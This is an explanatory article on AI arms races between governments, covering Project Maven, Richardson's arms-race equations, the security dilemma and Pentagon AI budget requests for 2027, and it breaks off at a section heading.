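# AI arms races between governments: money, talent and safety in defence and cybersecurity

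## What an AI arms race between governments is

An AI arms race between governments is a contest in which rival states build up military and cyber capability with artificial intelligence (AI), each partly in response to the other. Historians have long applied the term "arms race" to the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a strict test: two or more states of roughly comparable capability must raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. He took real growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and growth above 10 per cent as a sign of a race. Scharre (2021) later applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scholars dispute whether AI passes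 it, while officials and journalists mostly use the term more loosely, for any build-up in which each side keeps responding to the other.

Much of the rivalry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build nearly all of them, and a model can lose its place at the frontier within months. A state programme is AI work that a government funds and directs, in its own agencies or through contractors. One example is Project Maven, the best-known AI effort of the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the current administration calls the Department of War). Palantir, a private company, has built most of Maven's current software, but the Pentagon sets the tasks and pays. Defense One (2026) reported that in March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's central AI office. Maven was also to become a "program of record",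 a status that secures funding over longer periods.

Safety work means the testing, research and safeguards that keep an AI system reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines some of the qualities involved. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance outside the conditions it was designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct what it does. A system could have all four qualities and still serve an unlawful purpose, so safety work also includes safeguards against misuse.

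### Three contests under one name

The term "the AI race" covers several contests, which have different competitors and move at different speeds. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five between the United States and China, including the adoption of AI across the economy and the spread of each country's technology abroad. The three contests that matter most for military and cyber programmes are the races to build the most capable models, put AI into armed forces, and gain an advantage in cyber operations.

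Building the most capable models is mainly a contest between companies. Governments influence it through research funding, energy supply and export controls on advanced chips. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and security news outlet, cited estimates that put openly available Chinese models only three to seven months behind the best American ones.

Putting AI into armed forces takes much longer. The same article argues that a lead of a few months in models means little militarily, because armed forces need years to turn new technology into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes stall between the prototype and trusted use, where they need clean data, secure networks and clear lines of authority. Kahl and Mitre think that China has a structural advantage at this stage because of civil-military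 fusion, its policy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve the armed forces as well. A country can also adopt AI quickly without leading in models. Ukraine has no company at the frontier of model-building, yet the Center for European Policy Analysis, in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, ranks it as the world's fastest adopter of AI on the battlefield.

In cyber operations, an intelligence agency can use a new frontier model without redesigning a weapon or retraining an army, so a better model can improve its capabilities with far less delay. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that both attackers and defenders would use AI to work faster and more effectively.

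### What military and cyber AI does

Maven's original purpose was intelligence analysis. By 2017 the US military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Staff and a contractor labelled objects in existing footage, and developers trained computer-vision algorithms on the labels. The algorithms then picked out similar objects in new footage for an analyst to examine. The first version covered 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three.

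The present version, Maven Smart System, also supports targeting by combining data from many sources. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for them in the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts that at ten times what was possible before the system, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote during the campaign that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to a study of such systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The strike count doesn't show how carefully people could check each target at that pace.

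Military staffs use the same software for planning. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at a US Army corps, said it had let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. He has a stake in the system's reputation, and his claim comes second-hand from Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, a summary of reporting by The Economist.

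When Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian pilot and a drone, AI software on board can steer the drone to its target. CEPA reports that this has raised the success rate of strikes from as low as 20 per cent to as high as 80 per cent. Those are the two ends of a range, so the typical gain is probably smaller. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone does not meet that definition if the pilot has already picked the target and the software only completes the flight.

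Cyber AI works on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break in. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. Machines could do a simple version of this by 2016, when a system called Mayhem beat six other computers in a Pentagon competition for automated hacking and defence. A decade later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was testing Mythos, a frontier model from the company Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes the NSA using AI to look for flaws in American military networks so that it can fix them, and to search networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran for weaknesses. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into heavily protected foreign systems.

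### From Project Maven to 2024

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017. He wrote in the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), that the Pentagon had to move much faster on AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He named no rival state, and the project's first task was to support the war against Islamic State. The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its technology was soon used in that war.

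Cukor told a conference that summer that "we are in an AI arms race". He described a race between companies, including the five biggest internet firms, and concluded that the Pentagon could assemble what it needed only with commercial partners. Google was one of the first partners, but it withdrew after its employees protested against helping to identify targets for drone strikes. Palantir took over in 2019, according to *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express.

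China published its national AI plan less than three months after Work's memorandum. The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted the country to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The target for the core AI industry rose from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Most of the plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), concerns factories, hospitals, courts, cities and care for the elderly. One short section calls for closer ties between civilian and military research and for AI in command, decision-making and defence equipment. The planners justified the effort partly on the grounds that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security. They admitted that China still lagged in basic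 theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

In the United States, the alarm became a formal finding in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the commission, and Work was his deputy. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China was already a peer in many areas. They called the shortage of skilled people the greatest single obstacle to AI in national security. They asked for $40 billion in federal money for AI research and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Both men knew the subject at first hand, but neither was neutral. Work had founded the Pentagon's main AI project, and Schmidt had led the parent of a company that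 worked on it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies used the war to test cheap drones and, later, autonomous guidance. In 2024 the United States and China reached what The Indian Express describes as their only major agreement on AI weaponry, a non-binding pledge that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Two documents have shaped American policy since. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy based on the premise that military AI is a race and that speed wins it. On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum meant to speed up the military and intelligence agencies' use of advanced AI and to protect the technology from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

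### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

People in the defence business often compare the AI arms race to the nuclear one. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, has said that Russia, China and the United States are building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The comparison describes the countries' suspicion of each other more accurately than it describes the technology.

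The most obvious difference from the nuclear arms race is who builds the technology. Governments ran the programmes that produced nuclear weapons and have owned the weapons since. Private firms build frontier models for profit with investors' money, and the leading ones are not weapons makers, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out. A government that wants such a model for its armed forces has to buy it, persuade the owner or use legal pressure.

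AI also has civilian uses on a scale that nuclear technology never had. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, compares it to electricity and notes that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. Because of these civilian uses, a limit on AI itself, rather than on particular weapons, would restrict hospitals and factories too, and a rival who sees a new data centre cannot easily tell what it is for.

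Software is also easy to copy. A model's abilities, unlike enriched uranium, can spread over a network. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several routes, including published research, theft and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sometimes competitors can match a model after only seeing what it does. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without disclosing its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread slowly. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have given their owners leads lasting decades, because they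 depend on heavy investment and on manufacturing skill that nobody can write down. AI runs on such chips, so its hardware is much harder to copy than its software.

The last difference is that AI is hard to count. Cold War negotiators could set limits on missiles because each side could count the other's. Scharre notes that AI systems have no comparable unit, and that even spending is difficult to add up. One independent estimate found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget of more than $700 billion. There are so many other statistics, CEPA observes, that a careful selection can support almost any account of who is ahead. Intelligence officers rely instead on watching factory lines, military displays and weapons deals, which leaves plenty of room for assuming the worst.

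### From perceived threat to pressure on safety work

The chain of cause and effect begins with that assumption. In March 2026 Gabbard told Congress that the intelligence agencies considered China the most capable competitor in AI and believed it aimed to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Officials who accept such a warning ask for money for things such as computing power and autonomous systems. A working programme also needs experts and models, and most of the experts and nearly all the frontier models are in private companies, so governments try to recruit people and sign up suppliers. These efforts can fail if legislators refuse the money, experts prefer their present employers, or a company attaches conditions that a defence ministry will not accept.

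An arms race can put pressure on safety work, since testing takes time and a rival seems to be using that time. Scharre offers a precedent from before military AI, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The deadline came from the budget, not from a foreign rival, so a race would add to existing pressure. Fear of losing to a rival can also weaken rules for companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how politicians and AI firms cite the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue against safety regulation. However, armed forces have reasons to resist the pressure on safety, because they want equipment that works in bad conditions and under attack.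 Scharre notes that they often give up some performance to get it.

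## How one state's AI programme raises another's spending

The usual explanation of why one state arms when another does is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), traced it to the lack of any world authority that could enforce an agreement. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. States have fewer harmless options, because most of what protects them can also threaten others. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies.

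A state that wants only to keep what it has buys arms as insurance. Its rival can see the arms but not the motive, and knows that even if the present leaders can be trusted, their successors may want something else, so it arms too. The first state assumes that everyone knows its intentions are peaceful, and takes this response as proof of hostility. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that a nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty was showing a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way buys more arms, and both sides can end up poorer and less safe although neither meant to attack.

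In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson made this calculation about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, he never considered that neither country might build.

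The strength of the dilemma depends most on what a state would lose by being the only one to hold back. A country that could survive falling behind can wait for clear evidence of a threat, while one that could lose everything in a surprise attack has to react to the first ambiguous sign. The dilemma is also milder where defending is easier than attacking. Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressor for an insecure state, as British leaders did in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances. The theory explains how two cautious states can end up racing each other, but it doesn't show whether a particular rival is cautious.

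### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this action and reaction into mathematics. For two similar countries his equations are:

dx/dt = ky − mx + g

dy/dt = kx − my + g

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, usually measured as annual spending, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's level changes. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly a country responds to the other's arms. The term m stands for what Richardson called the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences, which slows growth as spending rises. The last term, g, is grievance, a push to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's arms and is negative for a country that is content.

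Spending settles where both rates of change are zero, which is at g/(m − k) when x equals y. Suppose g is 10, m is 1 and time is measured in years. Two countries that ignored each other (k = 0) would each settle at 10. They would each settle at 20 if k were 0.5, and at 100 if k were 0.9. If k is 1, spending never settles and rises by 10 every year. If k is above 1, spending grows without limit and at an increasing pace.

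| Reaction coefficient k | After 2 years, starting from zero | After 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 172 | no limit |

The second column matters for AI because the build-up is recent. After two years, a race that will eventually level off has reached 18 and a runaway race has reached 22, and no estimate of military AI spending is accurate enough to tell the two races apart.

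An arms race doesn't require grievance. If k is 1.1 and g is minus 10, two contented countries will arm without limit once both spend more than 100. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was "really only defensiveness". In his terms, people mistook a large k for a large g. Jervis reached much the same view through different reasoning.

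Slow reactions can also upset a balance that would otherwise hold. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) add a time lag to both the fear term and the restraint term to represent the time taken by intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction. They prove that the balance breaks down when the lag exceeds a threshold, which is a third of an earlier mathematician's figure. For two identical countries, the threshold is π/(2(m + k)), or about one year when k is 0.5. With a longer lag, the countries take turns overtaking each other by growing margins. Military procurement commonly takes more than a year, but the result is purely mathematical, and nobody has measured k or m for a real pair of countries in AI.

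Richardson tried his equations on real budgets. Between 1909 and 1913 the combined defence spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million to £289 million, and annual growth rose from 3 per cent to 21 per cent. When he plotted the yearly increases against total spending, the points lay almost on a straight line, whose slope implied that k exceeded m. He had only four points, however, and he had assumed that the two alliances reacted identically.

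The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys of the research find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most countries between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are more useful for sorting the causes of spending than for forecasting it.

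In military AI, k would be the extra money, chips or staff that a government adds each year for every unit of AI capability it believes its rival has. The restraining term m would cover budget limits, competing priorities and inertia. Inertia is considerable in the United States, where *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the military's adoption of AI. Keeping level with a rival is expensive because frontier models are soon outdated, although private investment lets a government respond without bearing the full cost.

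The equations may not fit AI perfectly. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argue that the equations fail for technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. Such a contest can settle at any of several levels, and arms control might move the rivals from a high level to a low one. The weaker side also has a reason to give up the contest and look for a different kind of weapon.

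### Why AI may strengthen the reaction

Governments react to what they believe a rival has, and AI capability is hard to observe. Jervis describes how officials who don't understand the security dilemma think they can "play it safe" when in doubt by adding arms. Planners who follow that rule use the worst plausible estimate, and Richardson's equations show how much this can raise spending. The two countries with a k of 0.5 settle at 20 if each judges the other correctly. If each overestimates the other by 80 per cent, both behave as though k were 0.9, and spending settles at 100. If each believes the other has twice what it has, k is in effect 1 and spending never settles.

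China displayed autonomous drones at a military parade in September 2025. The display "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was lagging behind, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. American planners could use the parade to estimate China's capabilities, but they could not tell from it how well the software flies the aircraft.

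Numbers can mislead in the same way. Representative Don Bacon, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber and information technologies, responded to the parade by saying that China's cyber command was ten times bigger than the American one and that the United States had to expand its own. His remarks, reported in DefenseScoop's *China’s military technology parade underscores need for more U.S. deterrents, experts say*, come close to Richardson's reaction term. But size is a poor measure of skill in cyber operations, where a few experts with a good model may do more than a large staff. Inspection could reduce such errors, and Jervis thought it was one of the better remedies for the security dilemma, but it works less well on software, which a government can copy, hide or replace.

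States also react more strongly when they fear a rival's decisive first move. In the debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union build one first. Supporters replied that catastrophe would then be "all but certain". People now talk about AI in similar terms. A senior US official who had recently left office told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it would have been "unilateral disarmament" to stop using Anthropic's Mythos model, which the NSA was testing.

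Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, had raised a similar worry in 2016. He asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that acted faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Jervis's point is that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, so fear of a rival's lead can raise spending even though any lead may be brief.

Wars between other countries give governments another reason to react. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly, and treats Ukraine as the clearest case of such a war serving as a laboratory for military AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The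 war has cut development cycles from years to months, though neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms.

As drones proved effective in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones, and AI for command and control. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield experience and parts, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. If leaders conclude that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons decide wars, each state has a reason to build more of them than its rivals.

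Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and the evidence they assemble supports that. They are unsure whether this makes a war between great powers more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured attacks, which suggests an advantage for defenders that would make the security dilemma milder. Kempkey and colleagues also concede that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war.

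It is also hard to estimate k, the strength of one state's reaction to the other's spending, from budgets alone. Washington and Beijing could both buy drones because both watched the war in Ukraine, without either reacting to the other. Their budgets would then rise together, as Richardson's equations predict for a positive k, even if k were zero.

### Spending that needs no rival

Causes inside a country can also raise its arms spending. A military-industrial complex can produce exponential growth in arms without any foreign stimulus, and the resulting figures look just like those of an arms race. Smith calls this the identification problem. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, went further. He thought that research on the histories of individual weapons made the action-reaction account highly dubious, and he attributed arms build-ups to each country's own armaments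 policy.

Agencies have an interest in larger budgets whatever a rival does. Janet Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, argue that the Pentagon uses AI partly as publicity to win more public money. They are declared critics, and motive is hard to prove from outside. A programme can also continue after it has failed, which is easier to see. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets that use AI. The partnership produced no effective prototype, but the Army transferred the contract to Anduril instead of ending it.

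That case comes from *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center study that also traces suppliers' influence on policy. Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors, and industry leaders have gained a larger role in deciding how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the technology they sell. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that the West has lost its power to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. He may believe this, but Palantir would also profit if Congress agreed with him.

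AI companies use the same language. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, in its submission, described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. Both companies were asking for favourable policy at the time.

Candidates for office have used the threat too. In a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, the entrepreneur Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now", and pointed to China's access to data and its investment in research, as Foreign Policy (2019) reported. A candidate risks little by giving such a warning, and voters have no way to check it.

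In Richardson's equations most of these pressures belong in g, though a company that exaggerates a rival country's strength also raises k. The two terms are hard to separate fully, because a domestic push in one country can set off a real reaction in the other. Suppose again that m is 1 and k is 0.9, and that lobbying adds one unit to g in the first country only. That country's spending settles 5.3 units higher, and its rival's settles 4.7 units higher. The lobbyists can then cite the rival's increase as proof that they were right.

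### Whether the label fits

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre accepted that the United States and China might meet part of Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, since they are roughly comparable and shape their policies around each other. But he thought AI spending was too low to meet the rest. The Pentagon's estimated AI spending for 2020 was $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its budget and far too little to cause the abnormal growth in military spending that Wallace required. Including private investment would raise the figure, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons, so the contest would look even less like an *arms* race. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He thought "security dilemma" was a more accurate term because it covers states that make each other less safe without spending wildly.

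The spending argument had a weakness from the start. Wallace's test concerns growth, but Scharre's figure is the level of spending in a single year, which can be low even when spending is growing very quickly.

It has weakened further since. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, well over 1 per cent of a budget of $1 trillion. This figure isn't comparable with the $5 billion of 2020, which is an outside estimate of AI research, because it includes remotely operated drones and a great deal of hardware. Taken at face value, the two figures would imply growth of about 18 per cent a year before inflation, well above Wallace's mark of 10 per cent. Toh and Ayoub still describe AI as a modest part of the whole, and find its exact share hard to determine. The whole defence budget grew by more than 13 per cent in that year, but one year doesn't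 establish a trend, and AI can account for little of the increase.

Scharre's point that AI is not itself a weapon has held up better. Wallace's test requires evidence that two rivals are spending more because of each other. American figures alone can't provide that, and China publishes little detail about its military budget. The 2026 request therefore removes Scharre's best reason for dismissing a race, but it doesn't show that one exists. His preferred term, "security dilemma", fits the evidence better, since a security dilemma would produce the kind of alarm that China's parade caused.

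### Separating reaction from domestic causes

The clearest evidence of a reaction would be a rule that ties the size of one country's forces to another's. Before 1914, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. A modern equivalent would be a published target that linked the Pentagon's computing power to China's. Without such a rule, internal records could show whether intelligence about a rival came before a budget request or officials added it later to justify a programme they already wanted.

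The timing and content of funding requests can also help show whether rivalry caused an increase. If China's September 2025 parade changed American plans, requests for autonomous drones should have risen afterwards by more than was already planned, and the extra money should have gone to the kinds of system that China displayed. If the causes were domestic, increases should follow elections, lobbying and the needs of existing suppliers. If countries with no serious rival are buying the same systems at the same pace, general modernisation explains more than rivalry does.

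Statistics will not soon settle whether one state's AI programme raises another's spending. The best predictor of a military budget is usually the previous year's budget, which leaves little variation for a rival's spending to explain. Smith points out that results also change with the choice of exchange rate, time lag and measure of arms. The India–Pakistan study used 36 years of data, whereas Project Maven began only in 2017.

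A better test is whether spending slows when a government comes to see its rival as less dangerous. It should slow if the government is reacting to the rival, and continue if the government is answering to its agencies and suppliers. Recent American policy provides a rough version of this test. In its 2022 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measured itself. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, the 2026 strategy ranks deterring China second, behind defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere.

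The push for military AI did not slow. The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 still called the change a race, and described it as fuelled by commercial innovation in America's private sector. This is some evidence for domestic causes, but it is far from conclusive. China is still the second priority, budgets take years to follow a change of strategy, and officials may fear China as much as before while ranking it lower on paper.

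## How much of the money requested for US military AI has been granted

The Pentagon requested about $100 billion for autonomous systems and AI computing for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. By 5 December, Congress had enacted none of it, and the White House had almost given up on the bill that would have supplied nearly all of it. Draft spending bills would provide between $1 billion and $4 billion for the Pentagon's main autonomous weapons programme.

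### How Congress provides the money

The base budget is the money Congress provides each year in its regular spending bills, which usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass certain spending outside those bills by simple majority. If the annual bills are late, Congress passes stopgap funding that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level.

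Congress also passes a defence policy bill every year. The bill authorises programmes and sets spending levels for them but provides no money, according to *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Congress can therefore approve a programme without funding it.

### What the Pentagon asked for

President Trump's $1.5 trillion figure covers all national defence, including work outside the Pentagon. The Pentagon's request was $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent more than its 2026 budget. It sought $1.1 trillion of this in the base budget and $350 billion through reconciliation, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026).

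The request included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command, which links the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services in one network. Of this, $46 billion would go to government-owned AI computing, $6.8 billion to putting AI tools into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion to Maven Smart System and a network for coordinating strikes, and $2.2 billion to research. The Pentagon doesn't itemise the remaining $1.2 billion.

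The Pentagon requested $20.5 billion for cyber operations and security. This includes a lot of ordinary network protection, and the Pentagon gives no separate amount for AI. The public documents also leave out classified programmes and most intelligence agency spending.

The most striking increase requested was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Its 2026 budget was $225 million, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the annual increase, because the Pentagon describes most of the $54.6 billion as a multi-year investment. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs a Senate armed services subcommittee, raised the increase at a hearing in May. She doubted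 that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons could keep up with growth on that scale.

The Pentagon sought 24 per cent of its total request through reconciliation, but 98 per cent of the money for the autonomous warfare group and at least 79 per cent of the money for AI and joint command. Cyber funding depended much less on reconciliation, since the reconciliation request has no section for it.

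Without the reconciliation money for drones, the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems grew far more slowly, to $14.8 billion. That is about 10 per cent more than the 2026 request for autonomy, if the two categories match.

### One computing plan with several names

Published figures for the AI computing plan range from $4.2 billion to $46 billion, mainly because officials and analysts use the same names for different parts of it. The Department of War calls the whole $46 billion the "AI Arsenal" in the *Overview* and "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which covers only the reconciliation request.

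An attachment to that document divides the money into three budget lines:

| Budget line | Amount | Name in other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | "AI Arsenal" in congressional research |
| Running costs, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion | none |
| Equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion | "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", also the name of the whole plan |

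The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) uses "AI Arsenal" only for the $29.5 billion line, so adding the AI Arsenal to Sovereign AI Infrastructure counts some of the money twice.

The plan would replace clusters of AI chips that different offices have bought separately. The Pentagon wants a central site for training models, regional computing centres near its military commands at home and abroad, and equipment in containers for the field. Some of the money would go to computing that contractors own and operate, so "government-owned" is not quite accurate. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* does not give the number of chips, a list of sites or a completion date.

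The Pentagon requested another $2.9 billion for AI through reconciliation. Of this, $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified. The other $500 million is for projects meant to show how quickly the Pentagon can adopt AI in areas such as intelligence reporting, maintenance and cyber operations. It isn't clear whether the $58.5 billion total includes this money.

### What Congress has offered

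On 24 June the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the House's spending bills, approved a $1.072 trillion defence bill by 34 votes to 27. The bill has $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). That is all the Pentagon requested for the group in the base budget, although it is 98 per cent less than the total request of $54.6 billion. The Pentagon requested nothing for the AI Arsenal in the base budget, so the committee had no request for it to consider.

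The House passed its version of the defence policy bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved another. Both would authorise the same $1 billion for the group. The Senate version would also limit the group's funds, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws require.

Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, released the committee's spending bill on 16 November. It moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the base budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* mentions "an additional $3 billion" for the autonomous warfare group, which could mean $3 billion in total or on top of the $1 billion requested. To make room, the bill cuts shipbuilding and research accounts, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07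 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. When Collins released the bill, she had not said whether her committee would meet to debate it, The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported.

The table compares the two bills. It includes the Golden Dome missile defence system because the Pentagon also sought nearly all of that system's funding through reconciliation.

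| Programme | Base request | Reconciliation request | House committee bill | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous warfare group | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $3 billion or $4 billion |
| AI computing | none | $46.0 billion | none listed | none listed |
| Golden Dome | $0.4 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $9.4 billion |

The Senate bill would fund just over half of the request for Golden Dome but at most about 7 per cent of the request for the autonomous warfare group. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions missile defence, munitions, drones and space systems, but not AI computing centres.

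None of this had become law by 30 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap that President Trump signed in September funds the government until 11 December. If the autonomous warfare group's whole 2026 budget carries over, the group gets about $44 million for the ten weeks the stopgap covers. Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat, expects Congress to extend the stopgap into March, with exceptions for urgent programmes, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*.

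The White House has sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wants. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes the main ones: more than $20 billion for submarines, $5 billion for Golden Dome, $400 million to redesign an aircraft carrier, higher munitions production and a start on a new battleship. It mentions neither AI computing nor the autonomous warfare group. Both may be on the full list, which is longer, but they were evidently not among its most prominent items.

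The Pentagon is going ahead with plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027. When Hegseth announced the command in September, the money for most of its drones had been requested through reconciliation but not yet granted.

### Why the reconciliation plan failed

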